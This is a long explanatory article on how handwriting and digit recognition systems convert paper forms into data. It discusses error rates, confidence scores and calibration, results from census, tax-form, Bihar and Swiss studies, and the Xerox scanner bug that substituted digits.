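# Automated reading of handwriting and digits: how far it can be trusted and which human checks remain

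## How a handwritten form becomes data

Handwriting recognition converts handwritten marks into characters that a computer can store, search and add up. Tax offices, census bureaus, insurers, banks and some election authorities use it to replace part of the typing that paper forms require. People in the trade usually call the software OCR, for optical character recognition. Its recogniser is the part that turns the image of a digit, a word or a whole field into characters. A field is one item on the form, such as an amount, a date or an identity number.

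Research on OCR began in the 1950s with printed type in fixed positions. Interest in handwriting on forms grew in the late 1980s, when images became cheap to collect and send and computers became fast enough to process them, according to a 1996 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Design, Integration, and Evaluation of Form-Based Handprint and OCR Systems*, by Wilson, Geist and colleagues. The US census first used high-speed OCR on handwritten answers in 2000. The Census Bureau's *Census 2000 Data Capture* (2004) puts the volume at 152 million forms.

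### From paper to stored value

Someone fills in a tax form by hand with a nine-digit identity number, a date of birth and an amount of money. Clerks open the envelope, separate the pages and scan them, though some services accept a phone photograph instead. From this point the software works on the image, so a bad image affects every later step. In the 2000 census, software checked each image for more than a dozen kinds of defect, and the processing centres ran 1.2 million forms through the system a second time. Clerks typed in the contents of forms that were too damaged to scan.

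The software then has to find the three answers. It has a template with the position of every box on the form, but paper rarely goes through a scanner straight. A system that NIST built and documented in full measured the tilt by tracing parallel lines across the image at a range of angles, adding up the black pixels along them, and choosing the angle with the strongest response. It rotated the image back, located the dominant printed lines and shifted the image until they matched the template. It then cut out each box and erased the printed frame, while trying to keep any pen stroke that crossed it.

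The identity number is now a strip of nine digits, and a recogniser that reads one digit at a time needs them separated. NIST's system started from patches of touching black pixels. A neatly written digit makes one patch, but a 5 with a detached top bar makes two, and two touching zeros make one. The software therefore merged and split patches based on the width of the pen stroke and the height of the writing. A wrong cut can produce eight or ten digits instead of nine, or a shape that nobody wrote. Many newer recognisers read a whole line or page without cutting it up, but they can also drop or add a character.

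The recogniser gives each reading a confidence score, which estimates how likely the reading is to be right. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the system accepts the reading; otherwise, it rejects the reading and passes the field to a person.

Consistency checks compare the values with rules about what can be true. A birth date in month 13 fails, and so does a total that differs from the sum of its lines. A failed check can send a field to a person even when the recogniser's score was high. The checks don't catch a misreading that breaks no rule, such as a birth year of 1961 read as 1967.

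People handle the fields that drop out of automated reading. In keying, a person types the content from the image or the paper. The census operators saw a snippet of the form, with the cursor already on the field they needed to key. In review, a person compares the machine's reading with the image and corrects any errors.

When two readings of the same field disagree, someone has to decide what it says, a step called adjudication. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2018 End-to-End Census Test Paper Data Capture Operational Assessment Study Plan* (2018), written for a rehearsal of the 2020 census, provided for keyers to re-enter 5% of the captured fields. Staff would adjudicate the differences and rework the whole batch if the sample contained too many errors. Australia's electoral commission, the AEC, repeats the entry for every Senate ballot paper. According to its *2025 federal election Central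 Senate Scrutiny* (2025), a human operator verifies the machine's reading, a second operator enters all the preferences blind, and discrepancies go to adjudication.

The last step is storage. The Census Bureau's 2018 design kept an image of each form that analysts could view with the captured data, and the AEC keeps the ballot papers in secure storage. The link back to the paper matters because a wrong identity number in a database looks no different from a correct one.

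### What counts as an error

A misread is a machine reading that differs from what the writer put on the paper. If a taxpayer meant 2,100 but wrote 1,200, a machine that stores 1,200 has read correctly. Not all studies use this definition. In *Evaluation of the Quality of the Data Capture System*, a study of the 2000 census, Conklin (2003) had trained evaluators judge what each respondent most likely intended, and counted an accurate reading of a respondent's writing mistake as an error.

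A misread does little damage if the system rejects the field, because a person will then type it. An unflagged misread is more dangerous because the system accepts it without raising a warning or sending the field to a person. The straight-through rate is the share of fields, or of whole documents, that the system accepts with no human involvement. The residual error rate is the share of fields still wrong after every check, including both unflagged misreads and mistakes by the people who type the fields.

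Error rates also depend on the unit counted. The character error rate is the number of characters the machine inserted, deleted or substituted, divided by the number of characters in the correct text. The field error rate is the share of fields with at least one wrong character. If a writer put down 40718 and the machine returned 4078, the character error rate for that field is one in five, and the whole field counts as wrong. Wilson and colleagues object that the field error rate treats a ten-letter word with one error the same as a word with ten. That is a fair complaint about words, because a reader can still make out "poeple", but a reader can't work out the correct identity number from one with a wrong digit.

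### What "98% accurate" can mean

Suppose a system processes 1,000 fields. It accepts 800 and rejects 200, and keyers enter 97% of the rejected fields correctly. The 80/20 split and the 97% keying accuracy were the U.S. Census Bureau's targets for 2018. The other counts are invented for the example.

| What is counted | Fields | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine readings of all fields, before any correction | 1,000 | 920 | 80 | 92.0% |
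| Machine readings that the system accepts | 800 | 784 | 16 | 98.0% |
| Machine readings that the system rejects | 200 | 136 | 64 | 68.0% |
| Rejected fields after keying | 200 | 194 | 6 | 97.0% |
| All fields in the finished data | 1,000 | 978 | 22 | 97.8% |

The seller of this system can call it 98% accurate, which is true of the accepted fields. A buyer who applies that figure to every machine reading will expect 20 misreads in 1,000, when there are 80. If the buyer then dismisses the keyers because of the figure, all 80 go into the database. A rival product that reads 98% of all fields correctly may be advertised with the same figure, although it makes a quarter as many misreads.

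A figure of 98% for finished data is even weaker evidence of how well the recogniser reads, since a mediocre one can reach it by rejecting many fields and leaving them to careful keyers. Accuracy on accepted fields has a similar weakness, because a stricter threshold raises it without improving the reading, provided the confidence scores are at all useful. The field error rate defined by Wilson and colleagues also depends on the threshold, since it divides by the number of accepted fields rather than all the fields on the forms. Such a figure therefore means little unless the acceptance rate is reported with it.

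The residual error rate in the example is 2.2%, from 16 unflagged misreads and 6 keying errors. If the software met the Census Bureau's 2018 target of 99% accuracy on accepted fields, the unflagged misreads would fall to 8 and the residual rate to 1.4%. Keyers would then make 6 of the 14 remaining errors while handling a fifth of the fields, partly because they get the hard ones.

Measurements from the 2000 census show the same spread in a working system. The U.S. Census Bureau reports that a research company of the Rochester Institute of Technology sampled the production data and found that 99.6% of accepted OCR fields were correct, as were more than 97.8% of keyed fields and 99.3% of handwritten fields after the two streams were merged. Conklin found error rates more than twice as high in both groups, typically 1.0% to 1.1% for accepted handwritten fields and 4.8% to 5.3% for fields sent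 to keying. The two studies used different samples and different rules for what counted as correct. Conklin's rules allowed small spelling differences but required the result to match what the respondent meant, and he regarded his rates as upper limits on the errors caused by the hardware and software alone.

Accuracy figures also depend on the test material. Lockheed Martin, which built the census system, complained that suppliers often base claims of 99% accuracy or more on prepared sets of characters, which give little idea of how a system will perform in use.

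Straight-through rates also depend on whether one counts fields, as a supplier might, or whole forms, as a manager might. If the system accepts 80% of fields, each form has ten fields, and acceptances are independent, only about 11% of forms (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times) get through without a person handling them.

### From one digit to a million numbers

Even a small error rate per digit produces many wrong numbers. If a recogniser reads each digit correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, it reads an n-digit number entirely correctly with probability pⁿ. At 99.5% accuracy per digit, it reads a nine-digit number correctly with probability 0.995⁹, or about 95.6%. About 44,000 in a million such numbers then contain an error, and only about one in 90 batches of 100 numbers is free of errors. Raising the accuracy to 99.9% per digit still leaves about 9,000 wrong numbers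 in a million, and reducing that to 1,000 requires a recogniser that misreads only about one digit in 9,000. These figures describe raw readings, and the number of unflagged misreads depends on which readings the system rejects.

Real errors tend to cluster in the same fields, as NIST's own results show. Its newer system read 96.3% of digits correctly on forms from 3,669 writers, with an average of 4.6 digits per field. If errors were independent, about 84% of fields would be entirely correct, or about 81% counting the extra digits the system inserted. The actual share was 86.0%, and the 20,859 errors fell in 14,355 fields, about 1.45 per wrong field. At that rate, the 45,000 wrong digits in the example of a million numbers would make about 31,000 numbers wrong instead of 44,000.

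Errors bunch together partly because of the processing chain. A wrong cut between two digits tends to damage both. A slight misalignment of the form usually does no harm, but Wilson and colleagues observe that past some point, recognition errors appear suddenly and multiply as the misalignment grows. Errors also bunch by writer, because a person whose 1s look like 7s writes them that way in every box. One group of writers in the NIST collection, drawn from a different population, had 77.5% of its digit fields read correctly, compared with 86% or more for every other group.

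When errors bunch together, fewer fields are wrong, but the wrong fields are concentrated on particular forms, batches and people. Conklin found significantly higher error rates for names in the regional census centres covering areas of Florida, Los Angeles and New York City where immigrants had traditionally concentrated, a difference hidden by a national average. Instructions can also produce clusters. The U.S. Census Bureau cites an error rate of nearly 45% in income fields filled with 9s, a code that keyers were supposed to enter only when an amount exceeded a limit.

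### What a rejection costs, and what a misread costs

A person has to key each rejected field. If a keyer needs six seconds for a field, the 200 rejections in the table take 20 minutes, whatever the fields contain. An organisation can plan for this work, but it may underestimate the time needed. The Census Bureau's first estimates of keying speed in 2000 were too optimistic, and it had to split the work into two passes, with the population counts first and the social and economic answers months later.

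According to Wilson and colleagues, OCR saves money only if running every form through the machine and keying what it rejects costs less than keying everything. They also call a system economically valueless if people must check and correct all of its output. The Australian Senate count is a reason to doubt that this always holds. People check every ballot there, and the AEC still states that scanning significantly reduces effort, time and cost, though it gives no figures. Even with full checking, a machine reading can replace one round of typing in a process that would otherwise need several.

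No such sum exists for unflagged misreads, because the harm depends on which number is wrong and what someone does with it. A single misread digit puts a taxpayer's account out by 6 if the machine reads 1,250 as 1,256, but by 6,000 if it reads 7,250. An age of 34 recorded as 35 barely moves a city's average. Some errors make no difference. For example, a census answer of "driving the truck" receives the same occupation code as "driving a truck". Any wrong digit in the identity number on the tax form will do harm. If the resulting number belongs to nobody, the payment sits unmatched until a clerk looks for its owner. If it belongs to another taxpayer, the payment goes to that person's record, and the mistake may go unnoticed until one of the two complains.

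## How recognisers read digits and words, and how accurate they are

How often a wrong digit reaches a taxpayer's record depends first on the recogniser. Some recognisers take one digit at a time, some take a line of writing in a single pass, and the newest generate text from the image of a whole page. Developers build all of them in much the same way, by running the software on images whose correct text they know and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until the output matches that text.

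### Reading a single digit

Recognisers for single digits are usually convolutional neural networks. Pant, Talukder and colleagues built one to read phone numbers from paper forms in the Indian state of Bihar, and describe it in *Use of Metric Learning for the Recognition of Handwritten Digits* (2022). Their software cuts each digit out of the scan and scales it to 32 by 32 pixels, each stored as a number for how dark it is.

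The software then passes small filters, each a three-by-three block of weights, over the grid. At each position, it multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the nine products. For example, a filter might have −1 in its left and right columns and 2 in its middle column. If ink counts as 1 and white paper as 0, a vertical stroke under the middle column gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. A horizontal stroke gives −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, and a solid black patch also gives 0. The results form a map of where the image has thin vertical strokes. Training sets the weights, and each layer of the network has many filters.

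Next, the software sets negative results to zero and keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block. This halves the height and width of the map and makes the exact position of a stroke matter less. The filters in the next layer work on these maps instead of the pixels, so they can respond to combinations of strokes, such as a corner or a loop. The Bihar network has five such rounds, which shrink the 32-by-32 grid to a single position. The last layers combine the values there into ten scores, one for each digit.

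A formula called softmax turns the ten scores, z₀ to z₉, into probabilities. The probability of digit k is

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₀) + e^(z₁) + … + e^(z₉))

If the scores are 4 for a 1, 3 for a 7, and 0 for each of the other eight digits, the denominator is e⁴ + e³ + 8e⁰ = 54.6 + 20.1 + 8 = 82.7. The 1 then gets a probability of 0.66, the 7 gets 0.24, and the others get about 0.01 each. The software returns a 1, with 0.66 as its confidence score. The ten probabilities always add up to one, even if the image is a smudge.

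In training, the penalty for an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct digit. Here it would be 0.42 if the writer put a 1 and 1.42 if the writer put a 7. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the penalty, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over many thousands of images.

### Reading a line without cutting it up

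The accuracy of a network that reads one digit at a time is limited by how well the digits are separated. In the early 1990s, some developers found ways to delay deciding where to cut. Wilson and colleagues describe a system from the research organisation ERIM that deliberately cut words into too many pieces. It cut the word "medical" into ten pieces, formed 34 candidates from single pieces and runs of neighbouring ones, and kept 24 of them as plausible letters. For each word in a dictionary, it then searched for the sequence of candidates that best spelled that word, scoring each sequence by multiplying the confidence scores of its letters.

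The research consortium MCC used a window that moved along the line. Its network identified a digit only when one was in the middle of the window, and it had an extra output for positions between digits. A person had to click on the centre of every digit in the training images.

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the method behind many later line recognisers, also has an extra output but needs no clicking. The software divides the line image into narrow vertical slices. For each slice, the network gives a probability to every character and to a "blank", which stands for no new character. A path is one choice of symbol for every slice. To turn a path into text, the software merges adjacent identical symbols and then deletes the blanks.

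Take a line of three slices, and allow only the symbols 1, 7 and blank. The network gives these symbols probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in the first slice, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 in the middle one, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 in the last. Five paths reduce to the number 17:

| Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Probability of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.192 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128 |
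| 1 | 7 | blank | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.016 |
| 1 | blank | 7 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.320 |
| blank | 1 | 7 | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.024 |

The probability of 17 is the sum of the five, or 0.68. In general, the probability of a text y given an image x is

P(y | x) = Σ p₁(π₁) × p₂(π₂) × … × p_T(π_T)

where T is the number of slices, pₜ(πₜ) is the probability of the path's symbol in slice t, and the sum runs over every path π that reduces to y. Training raises this sum for the correct text. The developers therefore need only the text of each line and not the position of each character in it.

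The blank also separates doubled characters. The path 1, 1, 1 reduces to a single 1, so three slices give 11 only if they are read as 1, blank, 1. If two equal digits are so close together that no slice between them is read as blank, a line recogniser returns one digit instead of two, even though it never cuts the line into separate characters.

### Generating text from a page

A vision-language model (VLM) joins an image network to a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. The image network divides the page into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. Further layers combine the lists, so the numbers for part of a stroke also reflect what surrounds it. The language model takes these lists together with an instruction, such as a request for the date of birth, and generates the answer piece by piece.

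The pieces, called tokens, can be single characters, parts of words or whole words. At each step the model uses softmax to give every token in its vocabulary a probability, which means many thousands of options instead of ten. It selects one, usually the most probable, adds it to the text and goes on until it selects a token that marks the end. The probability of the whole text is

P(text | image) = P(t₁ | image) × P(t₂ | image, t₁) × P(t₃ | image, t₁, t₂) × …

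where t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the tokens in order. Because every step depends on the text so far, learned patterns of language can make up for poor handwriting. After "Züric", a faint last letter does little harm. After the digits 407 in an identity number, any digit can follow, and only the ink can settle which one it is.

In *Handwriting Extraction and Analysis of Signature Lists in Swiss Popular Initiatives*, Peer, Gorges and colleagues (2026) describe a shift in handwriting research from line recognisers with connectionist temporal classification (CTC) to models that generate text, such as Microsoft's TrOCR, which works from the image of a single line. They give character error rates of about 3% for TrOCR and about 2% for recent vision-language models (VLMs) on IAM, a standard collection of handwritten English text.

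### From benchmark digits to census answers

The standard benchmark for single digits has long been MNIST, a set of 70,000 images that Yann LeCun and colleagues assembled in the 1990s from digits NIST had collected from census employees and high-school students. Each image shows one digit, centred and at a standard size, on a clean background. Pant and colleagues cite an accuracy of 99.05% for LeNet-5, an early convolutional network from LeCun's group, and 99.87% for a network published in 2020. On the 10,000 test images, that is 95 errors for LeNet-5 and 13 for the newer network. With so few errors, a handful of mislabelled digits in the benchmark can affect the comparison.

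NIST had already tested recognisers on isolated characters at a conference for the Census Bureau in 1992. Entrants from 26 organisations submitted results for about 60,000 digits and 24,000 letters. Wilson and colleagues report that about half the systems correctly read more than 95% of the digits, 90% of the capitals and 80% of the small letters. A person who read the same digits got about 98.5% right.

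Two years later, NIST set a harder test with real answers from the 1990 census. People had described their industry and occupation in phrases of about 13 characters, each written in one open box. Only ten of the more than 25 participants handed in results. Their systems got between 40% and 80% of the answers wrong when they had to read all of them, while the census keyers got 8.5% wrong. The best system matched the keyers only after it had rejected more than 45% of the answers. NIST counted field errors, which is a harsh measure for phrases, but it applied the same measure to the keyers. Many organisations entered both tests, and Wilson and colleagues found no correlation between their results on isolated characters in the first test and their results on census answers in the second.

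### Money amounts on a tax form

The best systems at the 1992 conference misread about 3% of the isolated digits. Garris and Dimmick (1994), in *Evaluating Form Designs for Optical Character Recognition*, found much higher error rates when NIST's own system also had to find and separate the digits. The Internal Revenue Service, which sponsored the study, supplied 570 experimental tax forms, which writers had filled in with the details of one of two invented taxpayers. The three versions of the form differed only in the money fields. One had a single long box for each amount, one had a separate box for each digit with gaps between the boxes, and one added two ovals to each separate box to guide the shape of the digit.

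The system had a character error rate of 20% across 14,336 money fields with the single long box. The rate fell to 12% with separate boxes and to 11% with separate boxes and ovals. The field error rates were almost the same, at 20%, 13% and 12%, which is odd because a whole amount should be misread much more often than a single digit.

The study's definition of field error explains this. A field is wrong if any character in the system's output differs from the value the writer was told to enter. A field that should be empty counts as correct if the system finds nothing in it. The data for Billy and Tina leave about 61% of the money fields empty, and these easy fields lower the average error rate. If the system made no mistakes on the empty fields, it got about half of the filled-in amounts wrong on the form with long boxes and about three in ten on the form with ovals. Any errors on empty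 fields would lower these two figures.

The definition also counts writers' mistakes as errors. If a writer skipped the wages field and the system correctly found it empty, the field still counts as wrong, with seven digits missing. Garris and Dimmick therefore checked the wages field by eye on every form. On 40 of the 169 forms with ovals, they found a wrong or missing amount, a crossing-out, a badly malformed digit, a stray mark or unwanted punctuation. On the remaining wages fields, one version of the system had character error rates of 11% with the long box, 6% with separate boxes and 3% with ovals. Form design therefore made a large difference even when writers followed the instructions. But writers made mistakes more often on the form with ovals than on the other two, so a person would have to handle more of its fields.

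### Two recent tests on real handwriting

Community workers in Bihar filled in forms with the phone numbers of women in local self-help groups, so that a health project could call the women with recorded messages. The forms had a separate box for each digit of a ten-digit number. Pant and colleagues had two operators label every digit on about 2,000 of the forms, producing 178,334 digits for training and testing. Their basic network read 99.1% of the test digits correctly, but only 93.5% of whole phone numbers on one version of the form and 92.0% on the other.

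Many of the errors involved digits that looked like a different digit, or unusual ways of writing the same one. The researchers responded with an extra stage of training on images in groups of three. The network turns each image into a list of 128 numbers. Images a and p show the same digit and image n shows a different one, and the penalty is

max(‖a − p‖² − ‖a − n‖² + 0.1, 0)

where ‖a − p‖ is the distance between the two lists. The penalty falls to zero once the squared distance to the different digit exceeds the squared distance to the matching digit by at least 0.1. Training therefore pulls versions of the same digit together and pushes lookalikes apart. It raised the share of phone numbers read correctly to 94.2% and 92.2%, a small gain. The paper's introduction gives slightly higher figures, 99.40% for digits and 94.66% for numbers. All of these figures describe the network's readings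 before any correction by data entry operators.

At best, about one phone number in 17 was wrong. Most wrong numbers had just one wrong digit (92% on one form and 87% on the other), which Pant and colleagues take as a sign that the errors are uncorrelated. If errors were independent at this rate, the share would be about 96%, so they still cluster somewhat. The network may also be slightly less accurate for new writers. Each community worker filled in about ten forms, and Pant and colleagues do not mention keeping a worker's forms together when they divided the data into training and test sets. If the forms were not kept together, the network was trained on handwriting from some of the test writers.

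The Swiss results are far worse. In a Swiss popular initiative, citizens collect signatures for a proposal on paper lists, and officials check the entries largely by hand. Peer and colleagues used the lists from a simulated initiative to promote alpine skiing, with 443 entries by 418 writers. They ran eight recognisers on them without any training on this kind of material. These are the character error rates of four, in per cent:

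| Recogniser | Surname | First name | Date of birth | Address | Whole line at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B (VLM) | 29.6 | 23.3 | 6.3 | 33.6 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (larger VLM) | 49.4 | 36.6 | 21.3 | 53.4 | 85.3 |
| TrOCR | 30.8 | 35.6 | 36.6 | 44.1 | 84.5 |
| Tesseract (mainly for print) | 79.3 | 78.6 | 66.2 | 80.3 | 95.5 |

The paper's abstract gives 29.6% as the error rate for first names, but the detailed results show that this is the rate for surnames and that the lowest rate for first names was 23.3%. Both figures are about ten times the error rate that such models reach on IAM. Dates had the lowest error rate, but 6.3% is still high for a date of birth. If errors were independent, about four in ten eight-digit dates would contain at least one.

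These results are a limited guide to what is possible now. The study tested only open VLMs that run on local machines, with at most 32 billion weights, and not the large commercial ones. The larger Qwen3 model did much worse than the smaller one, which suggests that settings and instructions mattered as well as ability. Peer and colleagues expect that training on similar entries would improve the results. Their figures describe what an office would get if it used such a recogniser on its forms without further training.

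### Why real forms are harder

Much of the accuracy is lost before the software tries to identify a character. Every participant in the 1994 census test found that separating phrases into letters was the step that limited accuracy. NIST's second form-reading system raised the share of digit fields read correctly from about 80% to 87% on forms from the same 2,100 writers. Wilson and colleagues credit this gain mainly to better separation of the digits, not to the new classifier. They also compared two commercial recognisers on digits written in boxes. On a cleaned set of images, the newer product made little more than half as many errors as the other. Its lead was much smaller on the uncleaned set, because the main source of error there was poor alignment of the forms, and both products received the same images.

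Alignment mattered just as much in Bihar, where the software lines up a scan with the blank form by matching small visual details in the two images. At first, it often matched a detail in one row of boxes with a similar one in another row. Pant and colleagues restricted it to matches at nearly the same height on the page, and accuracy on single digits rose from 97.7% to 99.1%. This removed about 60% of the errors without changing the network's design.

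A recogniser that can read text without first splitting it into characters still has to find the right field. Peer and colleagues tried using a VLM to locate the columns on the signature lists, but found it unreliable and marked the cells by hand. The error rates for names and dates in the table therefore depend on human help with the layout. When the recognisers had to read a whole line at once, even the best one, Qwen2-VL-7B, had an error rate of 77%. On the separate fields, it was much worse than Qwen3-VL-8B.

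Form design affects these steps because it influences where people write. On the American tax form, the boxes for Social Security numbers shared dashed sides, and people wrote across them. Even after Garris and Dimmick excluded fields with writers' mistakes, the character error rate there was 7% to 8%, compared with about 4% for money fields with separate boxes. When the software cut along the printed lines, it also left bits of neighbouring digits in the images. It then scaled the digit and the bits together, which distorted the digit. A new scaling step that ignored the bits reduced the character error rate from 31% to 24% in number fields other than money amounts.

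Design changes meant to help can also reduce accuracy. Pant and colleagues used lighter outlines in the second version of their form, put gaps between the boxes and printed small alignment marks at the corners. The software confused the marks in one row with those in the next, and accuracy fell. Workers in a different district filled in this version, so differences in handwriting may also have contributed.

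Recognisers also do badly on material that differs from their training images. In the Bihar study, a network trained on MNIST read only 65% of the digits from the researchers' own forms, while one trained on the forms read 99.5% of the MNIST digits. Digits from the forms vary more, and many include part of a box line or lack an edge, so training on them covers most of what MNIST contains. The 1992 conference had a similar imbalance. Its training digits came from census employees who had volunteered to return a questionnaire, and its test digits came from students who filled it in as a class exercise. Wilson and colleagues report that the employees' digits were a subset of the students'.

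Training on EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, gave only 12% to 15% accuracy on the Bihar forms. That is so close to the 10% expected from random guessing that a mismatch in image format seems a more likely cause than handwriting. But even a small change in how people form their digits can affect accuracy. The ovals on the tax form improved results with one of NIST's two classifiers, but the other did worse with ovals than with plain boxes because it could not handle the altered shapes.

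NIST's second system read 96% of digits correctly, but only about 90% of capital letters and about 80% of small letters. A dictionary can correct some of these errors. For a paragraph that writers copied from the US Constitution, the system had a dictionary of the 38 different words in the text. It recovered "tranquility" from the misread letters TRONGUIIJTY, but it often lost short words and got only 64% of the words right.

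Few forms have answers that a 38-word dictionary can cover. Wilson and colleagues explain that a bigger dictionary includes more of the correct answers but also more wrong words that resemble the recogniser's output. Past a certain size, adding words causes more errors than it prevents. The method works fairly well for occupations, because a modest list covers many of the answers, but badly for surnames, because many are rare and differ from another name by one letter. Peer and colleagues suggest checking addresses against public databases, which would at least expose streets that do not exist. Phone numbers have no list of likely answers, because almost any sequence of digits could be somebody's number.

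## Why misreads pass without a warning

When almost any sequence of digits could be a valid number, the only warning of a misread is a low confidence score, but many misreads receive high scores.

### Every mark becomes a digit

A network that reads single digits can give ten answers, and "this is not a digit" isn't one of them. Softmax compares the ten scores only with one another. Suppose someone crosses out a box, and the network gives the scribble a score of −6 for a 1 and −12 for each of the other nine digits. All ten scores are low, because the scribble looks like nothing in the training images. The probability of a 1 is still

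e^(−6) / (e^(−6) + 9e^(−12)) = 1 / (1 + 9e^(−6)) ≈ 0.98

A neat 1 with a score of 12, against 6 for every other digit, would also get 0.98, because softmax uses only the differences between the scores. It discards their overall level, which might have helped distinguish the scribble from the digit.

Garris and Dimmick found that stray marks were not rare on the tax forms they studied. If the software reads a stray mark in front of 1,250 as a 1, it records the taxpayer's wages as 11,250. Misread tallies inflated some published vote counts in Indonesia's 2024 election.

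Developers can add an eleventh answer for "no digit" and train the network on blanks, smudges and crossed-out boxes. This works for marks that resemble the ones in training, but a new kind of mark can still get a high score for one of the ten digits.

Training also tends to make the probability of the network's top choice too high. In the earlier example, scores of 4 for a 1 and 3 for a 7 gave the 1 a probability of 0.66 and a penalty of 0.42. If all the scores double, the probability rises to 0.88 and the penalty falls to 0.13, although the network still ranks the digits in the same order. Once a network gets nearly all its training images right, it can reduce the penalty further just by scaling up its scores. It will still misread some new images, and the larger scores make those mistakes look certain too.

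### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the agreement between confidence scores and actual accuracy. If a recogniser is well calibrated, 99% of the answers with a score of 0.99 are right. To check this, developers run the recogniser on fields whose correct content they know, sort the answers into bands by confidence score, and compare the average score in each band with the share of right answers. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

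ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|

where N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in band b, a_b is the share of those that are right, and c_b is their average confidence score. Here is an invented example with 1,000 digits:

| Confidence score | Answers | Average score | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 800 | 0.998 | 784 | 0.980 | 0.018 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 120 | 0.960 | 102 | 0.850 | 0.110 |
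| Below 0.90 | 80 | 0.700 | 44 | 0.550 | 0.150 |

The expected calibration error is 0.8 × 0.018 + 0.12 × 0.11 + 0.08 × 0.15, or about 0.04. On average, the scores are four percentage points higher than the accuracy.

The row with the smallest gap matters most for unflagged misreads. If the scores were accurate, a system that accepts every digit with a score of at least 0.99 would average 1.6 errors among the 800, but it makes 16. The difference is larger over a nine-digit identity number. If all nine digits have a score of 0.998 and errors are independent, the scores imply a 98% chance (0.998⁹) that the whole number is right. With an actual accuracy of 0.98 per digit, that chance is 83%.

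A low calibration error also doesn't prove that the scores are useful. This recogniser gets 930 of the 1,000 digits right. If it gave every answer a score of 0.93, its calibration error would be zero, but the scores couldn't help anyone decide which digits a person should check. The top band is hard to verify. If the score of 0.998 were accurate, a test with 1,000 such answers would contain about two errors, and finding none or four would prove little.

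Developers often correct overconfidence by dividing all ten scores by one number, called the temperature, before they apply softmax. They choose the number that makes confidence match accuracy most closely on a set of labelled images. A temperature of 2 would turn the doubled scores back into 4 and 3 and bring the 0.88 back to 0.66. The network still gives the same answers, including the wrong ones.

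### Handwriting unlike the training images

A temperature suits handwriting similar to the samples developers used to choose it, but with other handwriting the scores can be badly off. Many people in continental Europe write a 1 with a long upstroke, which makes it look much like an American 7. A network trained only on American digits may well read such a 1 as a 7 and give that reading a high score. Scores are low when an image falls between two shapes the network has learned to separate, but a digit written in a different convention may closely match the wrong shape.

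The network trained on MNIST read only 65% of the digits on the Bihar forms correctly. Expected calibration error is always at least the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy. An average confidence of 0.95 on those forms would therefore mean a calibration error of at least 0.30, and even an average of 0.80 would mean at least 0.15.

Recognisers for whole lines have the same weakness. Ayllon, Gandia and Calvo-Zaragoza (2026), in *Exploring In-Context Learning for Handwritten Text Recognition*, cite earlier research in which even the simplest designs transcribed poorly when the new handwriting differed too much from the training material. More complex designs, which have fewer built-in restrictions, lost more accuracy. Their remedy is to show a VLM some example lines with the correct text before the line it has to read, which they conclude could compete with conventional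 recognisers on unfamiliar collections. This should reduce misreads, but they measure character error rates, which don't show whether the remaining misreads come with low scores.

An average over all writers can hide a high error rate on unfamiliar handwriting. Suppose 95% of the accepted digits are in familiar handwriting, with 99.5% read correctly, and 5% are in unfamiliar handwriting, with 80% read correctly. The overall accuracy is 98.5%, which may satisfy the buyer. But about two-thirds of the misreads are in that 5%, and they probably affect a small group of people who learned to write in another country.

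### Digits that changed inside the scanner

A recogniser can read an image correctly and still return the wrong number if the image is wrong. In July 2013, the computer scientist David Kriesel reported such a case in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*. He and others had scanned a construction plan on a Xerox office machine and printed it again. The copy gave the area of one room as about 22 square metres and that of a much larger room next to it as 14. Both figures were sharp and neatly placed. Text recognition was off, so a recogniser could not have caused the error.

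The cause was the way the machine compressed its scans. It used JBIG2, an image format that can save space by reusing shapes that recur on a page. The software cuts the page into small segments, groups the ones that look alike, stores one from each group and pastes it wherever the others stood. If a 6 is grouped with an 8, the 6 can come back as a perfectly clear 8. A lossless version also stores the difference between each original segment and its replacement, so the original can be restored. Kriesel could not inspect Xerox's software, but he concluded that it had skipped this step.

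Ordinary compression damage makes a digit blurred or blocky, which warns the reader. Here the machine replaced one clean digit with another from the same page, in the same typeface. When Kriesel printed rows of numbers in 7-point Arial and scanned them, many 6s came back as 8s, while the 6s around them were unchanged. The false 8s had the dent on the left side that distinguishes an 8 from a 6. One machine made the same errors in the construction plan every time, and another produced different numbers in each of three runs.

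Context revealed the errors. The room sizes made no sense, and a 65 had become an 85 in a table of costs that should have risen from line to line. Few handwritten forms contain such clues. An altered digit in an identity or phone number would have looked normal.

Kriesel told Xerox the next day. Support staff had never heard of the problem, but they reproduced it. After a week without a solution, he published his findings. On 6 August, Rick Dastin, a Xerox vice-president, told him the company knew that one compression mode could substitute characters. The user guides contained a warning, but the mode was called "normal". The next day, Dastin assured customers in *Update on Scanning Issue* that they would not see the problem with the factory settings, which used a higher quality level. A reader replied that he had tested two models and found substitutions even at the highest quality. Xerox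 answered that it was confident he was seeing something else.

Kriesel then reproduced the errors at the factory compression level, with a resolution above the recommended minimum. On 11 August, Dastin acknowledged that a software bug also made substitutions possible at the factory and highest settings. In *Xerox scanning issue fully confirmed, indeed software bug*, Kriesel writes that the company told him the bug affected all compression modes on many models. The bug was eight years old by then, and he cites reseller data indicating that hundreds of thousands of the machines were in use.

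Nobody knows how often the software altered a digit in practice. Xerox (2013) called the errors unlikely with normal office documents and blamed "stress documents", meaning pages with small type, poor legibility, stray pixels or several rounds of scanning. Kriesel objected that the software had also replaced small characters that were perfectly readable in the original. Neither side could count the errors that went unnoticed, because people don't look for errors in a clean scan.

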